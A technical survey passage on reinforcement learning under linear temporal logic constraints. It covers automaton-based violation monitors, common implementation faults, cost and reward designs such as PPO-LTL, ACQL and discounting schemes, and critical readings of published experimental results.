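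Splitting φ into its conjuncts makes the copy unnecessary. FG goal has no bad prefix, so reaching a dead state in its automaton always means that a guess failed. The monitor for G ¬trap has no jump, so any run that reaches a dead state there has violated the formula. A conjunct that combines safety and liveness, such as G(pass → gap U lane), still needs the copy unless the designer splits it too.

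### Faults and how they show

A monitor with a fault rarely crashes. More often, training continues and produces plausible curves.

If the learner does not receive the automaton state, the violation signal looks random to it. The monitor for G(press → red U green) reports a violation when both lights are off in "pending", but not in "idle" if nobody is pressing the button. If a request is open on a quarter of the steps with both lights off, a learner that sees only the lights and the button can do no better than predict a violation probability of 0.25 for all of them. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their convergence analysis by working on the product of the environment and the automaton. In a small environment, the programmer can check for the problem by grouping logged steps with the same s, a and s′. If the signal varies within a group but no longer varies when the steps are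 also grouped by `q` and `v`, the learner needs those variables.

The same problem affects any other memory that the signal depends on. For automata with several accepting sets, Hasanbeig and colleagues keep a list of unvisited sets and reward only visits to those. The current automaton state does not always determine this list, although they argue that it does. For example, an automaton for GF a ∧ GF b may have a state "neither" for steps without a or b. The agent can be in "neither" before its first visit to a, when visiting a would earn a reward, and again afterwards, when visiting a earns nothing until the agent has reached b. Hidden memory does not always prevent learning from converging to an optimal policy. Shao and Kwiatkowska prove that their method does so even though they leave a counter that affects the reward out of their value estimates.

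Other faults leave more specific traces in the logs.

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| A misspelled name makes "trap" false everywhere | The monitor raises no alarm, even under random actions |
| The code and the automaton file list goal and trap in opposite orders | Alarms become more frequent as the agent gets better at reaching the goal |
| The simulator repeats each action for several frames and returns only the last one | A video shows the agent crossing the trap without an alarm |
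| The monitor reads each label one step late | The alarm comes with the following action, or never if the trap ends the episode |
| The simulator resets itself and returns the first state of the next episode in place of the last state | Alarms are missing at the ends of episodes |
| The code does not reset `q` and `v` | Each simulator reports one violation and then none for the rest of training |
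| The learner stores a reset as an ordinary step | The log contains moves from "broken" to "waiting", which the automaton does not allow |

The missing reset is especially deceptive because the resulting curve looks like that of an agent that has learned to be safe. If the code emits a signal at every step spent in a dead state, the same fault instead makes the cost jump to its maximum and stay there whatever the agent does. Counters and lists of unvisited accepting sets also need to be reset.

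Time limits cause a different kind of error. Hasanbeig and colleagues return the agent to its initial state at intervals because some environments have regions that it cannot leave. Shao and Kwiatkowska end episodes after a fixed number of steps. The experimenter chooses when to stop, so stopping does not show whether the requirement is met. If the copy is in "waiting" when time runs out, the verdict for φ is still inconclusive. Code that treats every episode without acceptance as a violation will report violations only at the last step, and their number will change with the time limit. For the same reason, the learner should estimate the value of continuing from the last pair of states instead of setting it to zero.

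Shao and Kwiatkowska assume that an environment state with no available actions leads back to itself forever, so its label repeats and the infinite trace is known. Under this convention, an agent that stops permanently in a cell not labelled goal violates FG goal, although the finite trace alone would not prove it.

### Tests with known answers

A designer can test the automaton before connecting it to an environment, using short traces whose last part repeats forever. A test program pairs every position in the trace with every automaton state, then connects the pairs by the transitions and jumps that the labels allow. The automaton accepts the trace if and only if the starting pair can reach a cycle that contains an accepting transition. A trace with five positions and the four-state automaton for φ give only 20 pairs. The test for the violation monitor is simpler and checks whether it raises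 an alarm at the correct label.

| Trace | Expected alarm | φ | Fault that this trace can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| {goal} forever | none | satisfied | goal and trap in the wrong order |
| {goal}, ∅, repeated forever | none | violated | GF goal in place of FG goal |
| {trap}, then {goal} forever | first label | violated | skipped start label |
| ∅, {goal, trap}, then {goal} forever | second label | violated | missing transition for a label with both propositions |
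| ∅, {goal}, {goal}, ∅, then {goal} forever, with a jump after the second label | none, but a failed guess at the fourth label | satisfied | failed guess reported as a violation |

GF and FG are easy to confuse. Shao and Kwiatkowska at one point describe the task FG a ∧ G ¬c as visiting a-states infinitely often while avoiding c. In their grid, GF a and FG a are equivalent because the only way to visit a-states infinitely often is to remain in one forever. They differ on the alternating trace, which satisfies GF a but not FG a.

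The designer needs a scripted agent to test the labelling function and the timing of the loop, because hand-written traces test neither. The agent enters the trap at a known step, once in an environment that continues afterwards and once in one that ends the episode there. The monitor should raise the alarm at the same step in both runs.

Shao and Kwiatkowska also test the learned policy, using the probabilistic model checker PRISM to compute the probability that it satisfies the formula. They note that earlier work judged policies indirectly, by inspecting value estimates or comparing rewards. Their code writes the Markov chain for the fixed policy in PRISM's language, with the automaton state as the policy's memory, and passes it to PRISM with the formula. Shao repeats this check every 10,000 training steps.

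In the grid that Shao and Kwiatkowska present, a random gate sends the agent towards a safe cell labeled a with probability 0.8 and to the cell labeled c with probability 0.2, so the best policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.8. Learning did not reach this policy when they set the upper bound on rewards too high or the discount factor too low, because the reward the agent was maximizing no longer matched the formula.

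PRISM checks the formula against the labels in the chain, so it can reveal a policy that did well only because the training automaton was wrong, but not a wrong labelling function if the same function supplies those labels. PRISM also needs the environment's transition probabilities, so the test works only for environments small and well understood enough to write down.

In the printed chain, each jump is a separate step during which the agent stays in its cell, so the trace that PRISM evaluates contains that cell's label one extra time. Repeating a label cannot change the truth of a formula without X, such as φ. For a formula that uses X to count steps, merging each jump with the environment action that follows it avoids the extra label.

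### Learning from several automaton states at once

The environment's response to an action does not depend on the automaton state. A single step from s to s′ therefore shows what would have happened from every automaton state, and Shao and Kwiatkowska use this to get more training data from each step. They call the method counterfactual imagining. It extends Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action in each state:

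1. The agent takes action a in s, and the environment moves to s′.
2. For every automaton state q̄, the program looks up where the label would have taken the automaton.
3. It computes the reward for that imagined transition and updates the estimate for action a in (s, q̄).
4. The actual run continues from the actual automaton state.

When an agent rests at the goal with its automaton in "waiting", the same step also updates the estimate for resting there in "committed", where the automaton takes an accepting transition. The agent can therefore learn, before it has ever jumped, that staying at the goal after a jump earns reward. The updates for "broken" and "failed" add nothing to the acceptance reward, because it is always zero from a dead state.

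Shao and Kwiatkowska tested the method on an 8 × 8 frozen lake, where the agent moves in the intended direction with probability ⅓ and otherwise slips sideways. The agent had to keep returning to one of two camps and never fall into a hole. With counterfactual updates, learning converged to the optimal policy after about 150,000 steps, while three earlier methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million. The task suits the method well because each step provides experience for both camps. On the grid with the random gate, the updates made learning faster but left it unstable, and the best results came from combining them with a reward that grows with the number of accepting states visited.

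The imagined steps do not come from the agent's run, so the learner must be able to use data that its current policy did not produce. Q-learning can do this, but proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues use, learns from recent steps of its own policy and cannot simply add imagined ones.

If the simulator ends an episode when the monitor raises an alarm, the end of the episode depends on the automaton state, so the program must work out separately for each imagined state whether the episode would have ended. With a parallel copy, it should replay the step from the pairs of `q` and `v` that can occur, not from `q` alone. The violation count must include only alarms from the actual run, because the agent did not make the imagined transitions.

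## Turning detected violations into costs

A monitor reports at each step whether a violation has just occurred, but a learner needs a numerical cost. The designer has to choose how large a cost to assign to each alarm and how often to apply it. These choices affect what the agent learns even if every alarm is correct. Only real violations should produce a cost, not failed guesses at the automaton's nondeterministic transitions.

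### When to charge, and how much

An agent with the requirement G ¬trap earns 1 for each step it spends at the goal in a 100-step episode. A detour around the trap leaves 70 steps at the goal, while a shortcut that enters the trap at step 5 leaves 90. A parcel worth 7 lies next to the goal, behind a second trap cell. If the agent fetches the parcel and returns, it loses three steps at the goal and enters that cell twice. If it fetches the parcel at the end of the episode, entering the cell at step 98, it has no time to return and enters the cell only once.

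The table shows the total reward minus the total charge.

| Charge | Detour | Shortcut | Shortcut, then parcel | Detour, parcel at the end | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70 | 90 | 94 | 74 | shortcut, then parcel |
| end the episode at the first entry | 70 | 0 | 0 | 67 | detour |
| 10 at the first entry only | 70 | 80 | 84 | 64 | shortcut, then parcel |
| 25 at the first entry only | 70 | 65 | 69 | 49 | detour |
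| 10 at every entry | 70 | 80 | 64 | 64 | shortcut |
| 1 at every step from the first entry on | 70 | −6 | −2 | 71 | detour, parcel at the end |

Ending the episode works here because the agent loses all the reward it could still have earned. If the task instead subtracts 1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, the detour returns −30, while entering the trap at step 5 ends the episode at −5, so the agent learns to head for the trap. Ending the episode also prevents the agent from learning how to recover from a violation.

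A one-time penalty must exceed 24 for the detour to be the best choice, and the designer rarely knows such a threshold in advance. After receiving the penalty, the agent has no incentive to avoid the trap for the rest of the episode. A policy that receives the automaton state can learn to avoid the trap in "waiting" and stop avoiding it in "broken".

A monitor in a dead state raises no further alarms, so the code has to restart it after each alarm to assign a cost to every entry into the trap. The designer must also decide whether an agent that stays in the trap for five steps incurs the cost once or five times. For a rule that creates obligations, such as G(press → red U green), restarting the monitor in "idle" cancels any that are still open.

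It is easy to charge at every later step by accident, by testing whether the automaton state is dead instead of whether it has just become dead. An early violation then costs 96 and a late one only 3, so the agent learns to postpone violations. With a discount factor γ and no time limit, a charge of c per step is worth c/(1 − γ) at the moment of the violation, which is 100 for c = 1 and γ = 0.99. A learner that estimates the value of continuing past the time limit would therefore treat the late crossing as costing about 100, and the detour without the parcel would be the best choice again.

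When there are several rules, the designer can give each one a weight. If a collision adds 10 to the cost and a lane crossing adds 1, one collision counts as much as ten lane crossings. A limit of 0.5 on the average total cost per episode allows a collision in every twentieth episode or a lane crossing in every second one. If the number of collisions must stay within a specific limit, collisions need a separate constraint.

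### How PPO-LTL adjusts the weight on cost

The designer can set a limit on cost and let the training program find the weight that enforces it, instead of fixing the penalty in advance. The problem is then to maximize the expected reward J_R subject to J_C ≤ d, where J_C is the expected cost and d is the limit. The Lagrangian combines reward and cost in one objective, J_R − λ(J_C − d), where the weight λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier.

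PPO-LTL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, applies this to costs from temporal-logic monitors. Each training round has four parts:

1. The agent acts in the environment while one monitor per rule reads the labels. When a monitor detects a transition that violates its rule, it issues a cost that depends on the rule's weight.
2. The program estimates an advantage for every action the agent took, which measures how much better the outcome was than the policy's average. It does this once for reward, giving Â_r, and once for the cost of each rule k, giving Â_c⁽ᵏ⁾.
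3. PPO updates the policy with the mixed advantage Â_mix = Â_r − Σₖ λₖ Â_c⁽ᵏ⁾.
4. The program updates each multiplier by λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + α_λ(Ĵ_C⁽ᵏ⁾ − dₖ)), where Ĵ_C⁽ᵏ⁾ is the measured cost, dₖ is its limit and α_λ is a step size.

PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and limits how far the probabilities can move in one round. Suppose turning towards the shortcut has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.5. With λ = 1, the mixed advantage is 1.5, so the agent takes the shortcut more often. With λ = 5, it is −0.5, so the agent takes it less often.

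Suppose the multiplier λ is 0.03, the step size is 0.01, the cost limit is 0.02 and the measured cost is 0.25. The new multiplier is 0.03 + 0.01 × (0.25 − 0.02) = 0.0323. If the cost then drops to 0.01, the next update gives 0.0322. The multiplier falls much more slowly than it rose because the cost can exceed a small limit by far more than it can fall below it. When λ reaches 0, the method is the same as plain PPO until the cost exceeds the limit again.

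The trap example shows how long this can take. Suppose each episode with a violation has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.02. The multiplier has to exceed 24 before the detour becomes the best choice. An agent that violates the rule in every episode raises the multiplier by only 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098 per update, so reaching 24 from zero takes about 2,450 updates. The limit also permits some violations. The best policy that meets it takes the detour in 98% of episodes and enters the trap in the other 2%.

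When each rule has its own multiplier λ and limit, a rule's weight mostly sets how quickly the learner reacts to that rule, unlike in a single sum. Multiplying a rule's cost and limit by w doesn't change which policies are permitted, but it makes the penalty on violations grow w² times as fast. The excess over the limit is w times as large, so λ grows w times as fast, and λ multiplies a cost that is also w times as large.

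### What the convergence theorem covers

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for an idealized version of PPO-LTL with one multiplier for the weighted sum of costs. In this version, the policy parameters stay in a bounded convex set, the multiplier stays between 0 and a maximum Λ, and the gradient estimates have bounded bias and variance. The theorem bounds two averages over T updates. The first measures how far the policy is from a stationary point, where an exact gradient update would leave it unchanged, and the second measures the same for the multiplier.

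For the policy, the bound is

√(2(Δ + 2ΛU_max)/(αT)) + O(√(σ² + a² + α)) + O((G_max² + σ² + a²)^¼),

where Δ is the range of the Lagrangian, α is the policy's step size, and a and σ bound the bias and spread of the gradient estimates. U_max is the largest gap between cost and limit that any policy in the set can have, and G_max is the largest gradient. Only the first term shrinks as training continues. The last one stays even if the gradient estimates are exact.

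The bound for the multiplier matters more for safety. As long as an exact update would keep λ within its allowed range, this bound applies to the gap between cost and limit. The gap never exceeds U_max, but the bound contains a term of order U_max that does not shrink. The proof leaves a second term that does not shrink, G_max²/(2β), under the square root, where β is the multiplier's step size. For β = 0.01, that term alone contributes about seven times G_max.

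The theorem therefore does not establish that the cost will fall to its limit, although Zhang and colleagues conclude from it that PPO-LTL can stably reduce violations. It also gives no guarantee for single episodes. The automaton's only role in the proof is to make the cost depend on the current product state, so the same bound would hold for any bounded cost that depends on that state.

### Violations in the CARLA driving simulator

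Zhang and colleagues tested PPO-LTL in the CARLA driving simulator with 100,000 training steps and three random seeds. They define the collision rate as collisions divided by steps, and route completion as the share of the target distance the car covers. The table includes some of their additional runs.

| Method | Collision rate | Route completion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 |
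| PPO-Lagrangian, without temporal rules | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 0.077 ± 0.051 |
| PPO-LTL, limit 0.02 | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 |
| PPO-LTL, limit 0.05 | 0.273 ± 0.199 | 0.020 ± 0.023 |
| PPO-LTL, limit 0.1 | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 |
| PPO-LTL without the collision rule | 0.159 ± 0.027 | 0.009 ± 0.003 |
| Collision costs only, loosest setting | 0.193 ± 0.081 | 0.269 ± 0.297 |

The strict variant's average collision rate is 45% lower than plain PPO's, but the spreads overlap. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the three seeds, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a reduction of about 0.37 to an increase of about 0.14, so the data are compatible with either a large improvement or none.

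The other runs give more reason for caution. With a limit of 0.05, which is between the limits of the two main variants, the average collision rate is higher than plain PPO's. The rate is about as low without the collision rule as with it. The loosest collision-only variant, which uses no temporal rules, has an average collision rate close to that of PPO-LTL with a limit of 0.1.

Route completion is the better evidence for the method. With a limit of 0.1, the car covers 23.6% of its route, against 1.3% for plain PPO, a gap much larger than the spread between seeds. The collision-only variant reaches a similar average but varies widely. None of these cars averages more than about a quarter of its route, so the results reflect early training rather than competent driving.

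Zhang and colleagues list 154.3 collisions and an episode length of 703 steps for the strict variant, and 8.0 collisions and 4,030 steps for plain PPO. Neither rate follows from these figures. They call a baseline with 164.3 collisions reckless, although their own strict variant has nearly as many.

The strict variant also appears to exceed its cost limit. Its reported cost is 0.25, more than twelve times its limit of 0.02. Zhang and colleagues define the reported cost as the average per episode and use the same symbol for it in the multiplier update, which suggests that cost and limit share a unit. The final multipliers point the same way:

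| Limit | Reported cost | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 (strict variant) | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 (looser variant) | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The multiplier is positive when the cost is above the limit and zero when it is below. This is consistent with the update rule if the cost and the limit use the same unit. A per-step cost would not fit this pattern, because 0.25 spread over 703 steps is far below the limit of 0.02 and would have pushed the multiplier towards zero. The strict variant probably did not satisfy its constraint by the end of training.

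Zhang and colleagues do not list the rule weights, so readers cannot convert the cost back into a number of violations. At 0.143 collisions per step, an episode of 703 steps would contain about 100 collisions. If each one added to the cost, a total cost of 0.25 would mean a weight of at most 0.0025 per collision. Published results should therefore include the weights, the conditions under which a violation adds to the cost, and the number of violations of each rule.

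### Violations in ZonesEnv

In ZonesEnv, a point robot moves among coloured zones and has to follow rules such as "avoid blue until green". Training lasted 200,000 steps, again with three seeds.

| Method | Reward | Wall hits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 17.95 ± 0.84 | 3.7 ± 2.1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.23 ± 1.51 | 6.0 ± 2.0% |
| PPO-LTL, strict | 17.86 ± 0.73 | 4.3 ± 3.5% |
| PPO-LTL, looser | 18.61 ± 0.67 | 4.7 ± 3.1% |

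Plain PPO hits the wall least often, though the differences from PPO-LTL are well within the spread. The relevant measure for this experiment is the cost of breaking the temporal rules, because hitting a wall does not break a rule about the order of blue and green zones. Zhang and colleagues report that cost only for PPO-Lagrangian, at 56.98, so the experiment cannot show that PPO-LTL breaks the temporal rules less often.

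PPO-Lagrangian ended with a multiplier of 0.00 despite this high cost. If the violations had counted towards its constraint, the multiplier should have risen, so the baseline probably trained without any cost for the temporal rules. In that case, the comparison shows the effect of adding a cost for the rules, not of using an automaton to do so.

Neither experiment compares LDBAs with another type of automaton. Rules against collisions and lane crossings are safety requirements, for which a small deterministic monitor raises the same alarms. The results therefore provide no evidence that limit-determinism itself reduces violations.

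### Predicting whether a violation will ever occur

When costs are summed, ten violations count as ten times as bad as one. If a single violation already counts as failure, the learner only needs to predict whether one will ever occur. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) uses this idea in its method, ACQL.

The program first finds the dead states of a deterministic Büchi automaton. For each other state q, it collects the conditions on the transitions from q into a dead state and negates them to get S(q), the condition that must hold while the automaton is in q. For example, if a robot must avoid a region until it reaches its first goal, S(q) forbids the region at the start and nothing after the robot reaches that goal.

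ACQL then measures how well the agent meets S(q) with a safety margin c, which is positive when the condition holds and negative when it fails. To compute c, each proposition has to come from a real-valued function of the environment state, such as the distance to an obstacle. The policy has to keep the expected value of the smallest future margin above a limit, normally 0. If the margins are 0.8, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.6, the smallest is −0.2, and it stays −0.2 however often the agent returns to the state with that margin.

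The learner keeps two estimates for every action, Qʳ for future reward and Qᶜ for the smallest future margin. Among the actions with Qᶜ above the limit, it chooses the one with the highest Qʳ, so there is no multiplier to adjust. It updates Qᶜ towards

γ_c · min{c, Qᶜ(next state, next action)} + (1 − γ_c) · c,

where γ_c is a separate discount factor for safety. Suppose the current margin is 0.3 and the next and last one is −0.2. With γ_c = 0.5, the target is 0.05, so the action looks safe. With γ_c = 0.9, it is −0.15, and the learner rejects the action. ACQL therefore moves γ_c towards 1 during training.

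Manganaris and colleagues prove that both estimates converge if there are finitely many states and actions and the step sizes shrink at suitable rates. They state that Qᶜ converges to the expected smallest margin, but this is not generally true in a random environment. Suppose the margin is 0.5 now and 1 at the next step, then becomes 1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected minimum is −0.25, but with γ_c = 1 the update gives 0, because it averages the two possible final margins before taking the minimum with the earlier ones.

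The constraint also allows some violations in a random environment. If the smallest margin is 0.9 with probability 0.8 and −0.5 with probability 0.2, its average is 0.62, so the policy satisfies the constraint but breaks the rule in a fifth of its episodes. To limit the probability of a violation, the designer could use a cost of 1 at the first violation and 0 otherwise. The expected undiscounted sum of these costs equals the probability of a violation.

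The experiments compare ACQL with two simpler ways of handling violations. CRM-RS, a method based on reward machines, ends the episode when the automaton enters a dead state. The Logical Options Framework (LOF) trains a separate policy for each subgoal and subtracts 1,000 from the reward at every step that violates a safety condition. Each simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden region. The table shows the percentage of test episodes that satisfied the whole requirement, averaged over five seeds.

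| Robot | ACQL | LOF: −1,000 per violating step | CRM-RS: end the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 100.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Quadcopter | 95.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 85.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |

CRM-RS also failed on most tasks without a forbidden region, so ending the episode cannot fully explain its results. LOF succeeded in 76% to 100% of episodes on those tasks, so adding a safety rule clearly affected its performance. ACQL has another advantage over both, since it learns from failed attempts by treating the places the agent reached as its goals. Without this technique, ACQL's success rate fell from 91.5% to 12.9%.

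In an ablation that tests cost design more directly, Manganaris and colleagues replaced the smallest margin in ACQL with a discounted sum of costs, kept the rest of the algorithm unchanged, and chose the best of four cost limits. Success on the safety tasks dropped from 75.4% to 4.6%. The new costs were positive only once a violation had occurred, so the agent also lost information about how close it was to a violation, which may explain part of the drop. The ablation didn't test a Lagrange multiplier, so it doesn't show that PPO-LTL would fail on the same tasks.

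Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy for a robot arm to reach three points inside a cabinet without touching the wall or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated test runs, and they then used it on the real arm. ACQL needs a deterministic Büchi automaton, so it cannot handle FG goal or φ as a whole. It could enforce G ¬trap while another method guides the agent towards staying at the goal.

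### Rules that cannot all be met

Sometimes no policy can satisfy the whole formula. Suppose a robot has to visit regions a and b infinitely often, but obstacles surround b. Every policy then satisfies (GF a) ∧ (GF b) with probability 0, so a learner that maximizes the satisfaction probability has no reason to prefer visiting region a infinitely often over standing still.

*Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) handles such cases by relaxing the product. At each step, the agent chooses both an environment action and the label that the automaton will read. The chosen label can differ from the true one, but this incurs a cost equal to the smallest number of propositions whose truth values would have to change to permit the automaton's move, or zero if the move is a jump.

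With the four-state automaton for φ, the costs look like this:

| Automaton state | True label | Label the agent chooses | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | {trap} | ∅ | 1 | stays in "waiting" instead of entering "broken" |
| committed | {goal} | {goal} | 0 | ordinary accepting transition |
| committed | ∅ | {goal} | 1 | accepting transition away from the goal |
| committed | {trap} | {goal} | 2 | accepting transition in the trap |

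A violation no longer leads to a dead state, so the agent incurs a cost and can continue with the rest of the requirement. The learner maximizes the reward for acceptance minus β times the violation cost. Cai and colleagues prove that, with a suitable reward, β and discount factor, the best policy satisfies the acceptance condition of the relaxed product. Reducing violations is a secondary goal. Acceptance in the relaxed product can rely on labels that never occurred, so the total violation cost must also be zero for acceptance to show that the trace satisfies the original formula.

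Cai and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 25 cells, where a robot had to keep visiting three bases and a supply station while avoiding obstacles. Possible obstacles surrounded one of the bases. The robot visited that base when the risk of hitting an obstacle was low and skipped it when the risk was high. In a simulated office with six rooms to visit, the robot kept visiting the open rooms after two doors had closed. They present these results as example trajectories and reward curves, without counting violations over repeated runs.

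The low-risk case shows the danger of relaxing a safety rule, because the agent then avoids obstacles only if the penalty outweighs the reward for entering them. In the trap example, the shortcut gives the agent 20 more steps at the goal than the detour. If each extra step earned 10, the acceptance reward in these experiments, the shortcut would add 200 to the total reward. With β = 8, the value in one of the grid tests, entering the trap once would subtract only 8.

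For this reason, Cai and colleagues suggest splitting a task into a hard part and a soft part, each with its own automaton, and relaxing only the soft part. For φ, the hard part would be G ¬trap and the soft part FG goal. The agent could then accept a penalty for time away from an unreachable goal, but entering the trap would remain a violation whatever penalty it accepted.

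## Requirements whose violation never shows in a finite run

No finite trace violates FG goal, so a penalty based on alarms stays at zero no matter how long the agent goes without settling at the goal. The usual remedy is to reward accepting transitions instead of penalizing violations. In the four-state LDBA for φ, the only accepting transition is the {goal} loop at "committed", so the agent receives reward by jumping to "committed" and then staying at the goal.

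### Why a fixed reward per accepting transition can fail

The simplest scheme gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and discounts later rewards by γ per step. With γ = 0.99, the policy that Hahn and colleagues consider better, which is certain to accept at every tenth step, has an expected return of γ⁹ + γ¹⁹ + γ²⁹ + …, or about 9.6. Their second policy has a probability of ½ of accepting at every step and a probability of ½ of never accepting, so its expected return is 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. The learner therefore prefers the policy that violates the requirement with probability ½. A higher γ does not change this, because the second policy accepts five times as often on average.

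This conflict arises for requirements such as GF goal, where successful policies can differ in how often they accept. In the LDBA for φ, every accepting run eventually takes an accepting transition at every step, so a plain reward ranks policies correctly once γ is close enough to 1. At a lower γ, the reward can still favor a faster policy over a more reliable one. For example, one route to a permanent stay at the goal might take 10 steps and succeed with probability 0.6, while another takes 90 steps and always succeeds. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted return is about 54 for the first and 40 for the second.

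### Ending the run at random

Hahn and colleagues remove the effect of frequency by adding to the product a target state that the agent never leaves. Each accepting transition leads to the target with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is between 0 and 1. Otherwise, the run continues as before. The learner then maximizes the probability of reaching the target.

With ζ = 0.99, each accepting transition has a 1% chance of ending the run in the target. A run with ten accepting transitions reaches the target with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, and a run with 500 reaches it with probability 99.3%. A run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1, however far apart they are. The policy that accepts at every tenth step now has the value 1, and the policy whose run is accepting with probability ½ has the value 0.5.

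The value can still be too high, because a run that fails in the end may take some accepting transitions first. Suppose a policy for φ succeeds with probability 0.80 and otherwise stays at the goal for ten steps after its jump before slipping off. Its value is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.096 = 0.819. A second policy that succeeds with probability 0.81 and never accepts on a failed run has value 0.81, so the learner chooses the worse policy. With ζ = 0.999, the first policy's value drops to 0.802, and the learner chooses the better one.

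In general, the excess is at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run enters the set of states where it stays. In the example, f is 2 and the success probabilities differ by 0.01, so any ζ above 0.995 is enough. Hahn and colleagues prove that every finite environment has such a threshold, but calculating it requires transition probabilities that the learner does not know. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every ζ works in theory, because a policy has value 1 only if it never fails.

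An agent that learns from samples can still end up with a suboptimal policy if ζ is too low. Hahn and colleagues built a model with two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions along the way but ends in a region without any, while the second has none until it reaches a region where the agent can accept forever. Taking the second chain is optimal for every ζ. But after 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, Q-learning gave the two chains equal values when ζ was low, so the resulting policy chose between them at random and succeeded with probability 0.5. The estimate for the first chain fell to its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

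At each accepting transition, the training loop can, with probability 1 − ζ, end the episode with a reward of 1. This shortens a successful agent's episodes, so the designer should report trap entries per step as well as per episode.

Without discounting, the agent also gains nothing by jumping sooner. In a goal cell where it can stay forever, jumping now and jumping later both have value 1. If the learned policy always breaks this tie in favour of waiting, the agent never jumps. Mungojerrie, the tool that Hahn and colleagues wrote for these experiments, avoids this by choosing at random among the actions with the highest value, so the agent eventually jumps.

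### Two discount factors

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out another problem with the undiscounted version. If every estimate starts at 1, Q-learning may never lower any of them, even where the agent cannot reach the goal, because a state whose successors all have the estimate 1 keeps that estimate too. A discount factor below 1 at every step leaves only one consistent set of values.

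Their scheme puts acceptance marks on states and uses one discount factor, γ_B, in accepting states and another, γ, everywhere else:

| Product state s | Reward R(s) | Discount Γ(s) |
|---|---|---|
| accepting | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| any other | 0 | γ |

The return is R(s₀) + Γ(s₀)R(s₁) + Γ(s₀)Γ(s₁)R(s₂) + …, so each reward is multiplied by the discounts of all earlier states. At an accepting state, this gives the same expected value as ending the run with probability 1 − γ_B and giving a reward of 1 if it ends. The scheme is the ζ reduction without the random draw and with a slight discount on all other steps.

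Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value of a policy approaches its satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1, provided that

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0.

Both factors must approach 1, but γ must do so faster, as when γ_B = 1 − √(1 − γ).

A policy that visits an accepting state at every n-th step shows why the condition is necessary. Its value from such a visit is (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γⁿ⁻¹). If the two factors are equal, this tends to 1/n as they approach 1, and the frequency of acceptance matters as much as under the plain reward. With the values that Bozkurt and colleagues used, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the policy's value is 0.991 for n = 10 but 0.504 for n = 1,000. The latter is slightly more than the value of a policy that has a ½ chance of accepting at every step and otherwise never accepts. A designer should therefore estimate the longest cycle the task may need and make n(1 − γ) much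 smaller than 1 − γ_B for that n.

In one test, a robot on a 20-cell grid had to settle in one of two kinds of safe cell and never enter an unsafe one. It moved as intended with probability 0.8 and slipped sideways otherwise. The shortest route carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned a longer route that reaches a safe cell with probability 1. The estimates were least accurate in the cells next to unsafe cells, where the return was close to 1 in 80% of the runs and 0 in the rest. In a second test, with a 47-state LDBA and 940 product states, a robot learned to alternate between checking on a baby and returning to its charger.

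For φ, these rewards account for both halves of the formula, because the automaton cannot accept after the agent enters the trap. But after a failed guess, the reward is zero whatever the agent does, so only a separate cost still discourages it from entering the trap.

### Rewarding partial progress

Neither scheme rewards a learner until its first accepting transition. The wait can be long for a requirement such as (GF a) ∧ (GF b) ∧ (G ¬c), under which the agent must keep visiting a and b. An automaton with a single accepting set must fix an order, such as a before b, so the agent gets a reward only after a complete round. A generalized Büchi automaton has one accepting set for each recurring task, so the agent can get a reward for each task separately.

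The program must then remember which sets the agent has already visited, or the agent could earn reward forever by visiting a alone. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, add this memory to the automaton state as a vector with one bit for each accepting set:

1. The vector starts with a 0 for every set.
2. When the agent takes a transition from a set whose bit is 0, it receives a fixed reward and the bit becomes 1.
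3. Further transitions from that set earn nothing.
4. When every bit is 1, the whole vector returns to 0 and a new round begins.

The agent can now visit a and b in either order and receives a reward for each, but the automaton is larger. For n accepting sets, it has about (2ⁿ − 1)/n times as many states as the version with a single set, which is 1.5 times for two sets, 6.2 times for five and 102 times for ten.

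Oura and colleagues tested the method on a robot that had to keep entering two of the eight rooms on a corridor and avoid four others. Across 100 training sessions, the robot learned faster with this method than with the single-set automaton. They also tried the reward of Hasanbeig and colleagues, which keeps the list of unvisited sets outside the automaton state. The robot was then in the same product state every time it stood in the corridor, so a deterministic policy always sent it to the same room and it failed the task.

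Oura and colleagues prove only the weak guarantee that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability above 0, a learner with γ close enough to 1 finds such a policy. They leave maximizing that probability to future work. The memory vector does not cause this limitation. A run that earns infinitely many rewards must complete infinitely many rounds, so the rewarded transitions form an ordinary Büchi condition. A designer can therefore apply the ζ reduction or the two discount factors to them. This has no benefit for φ, because one accepting set is enough.

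### Learning in a single unbroken run

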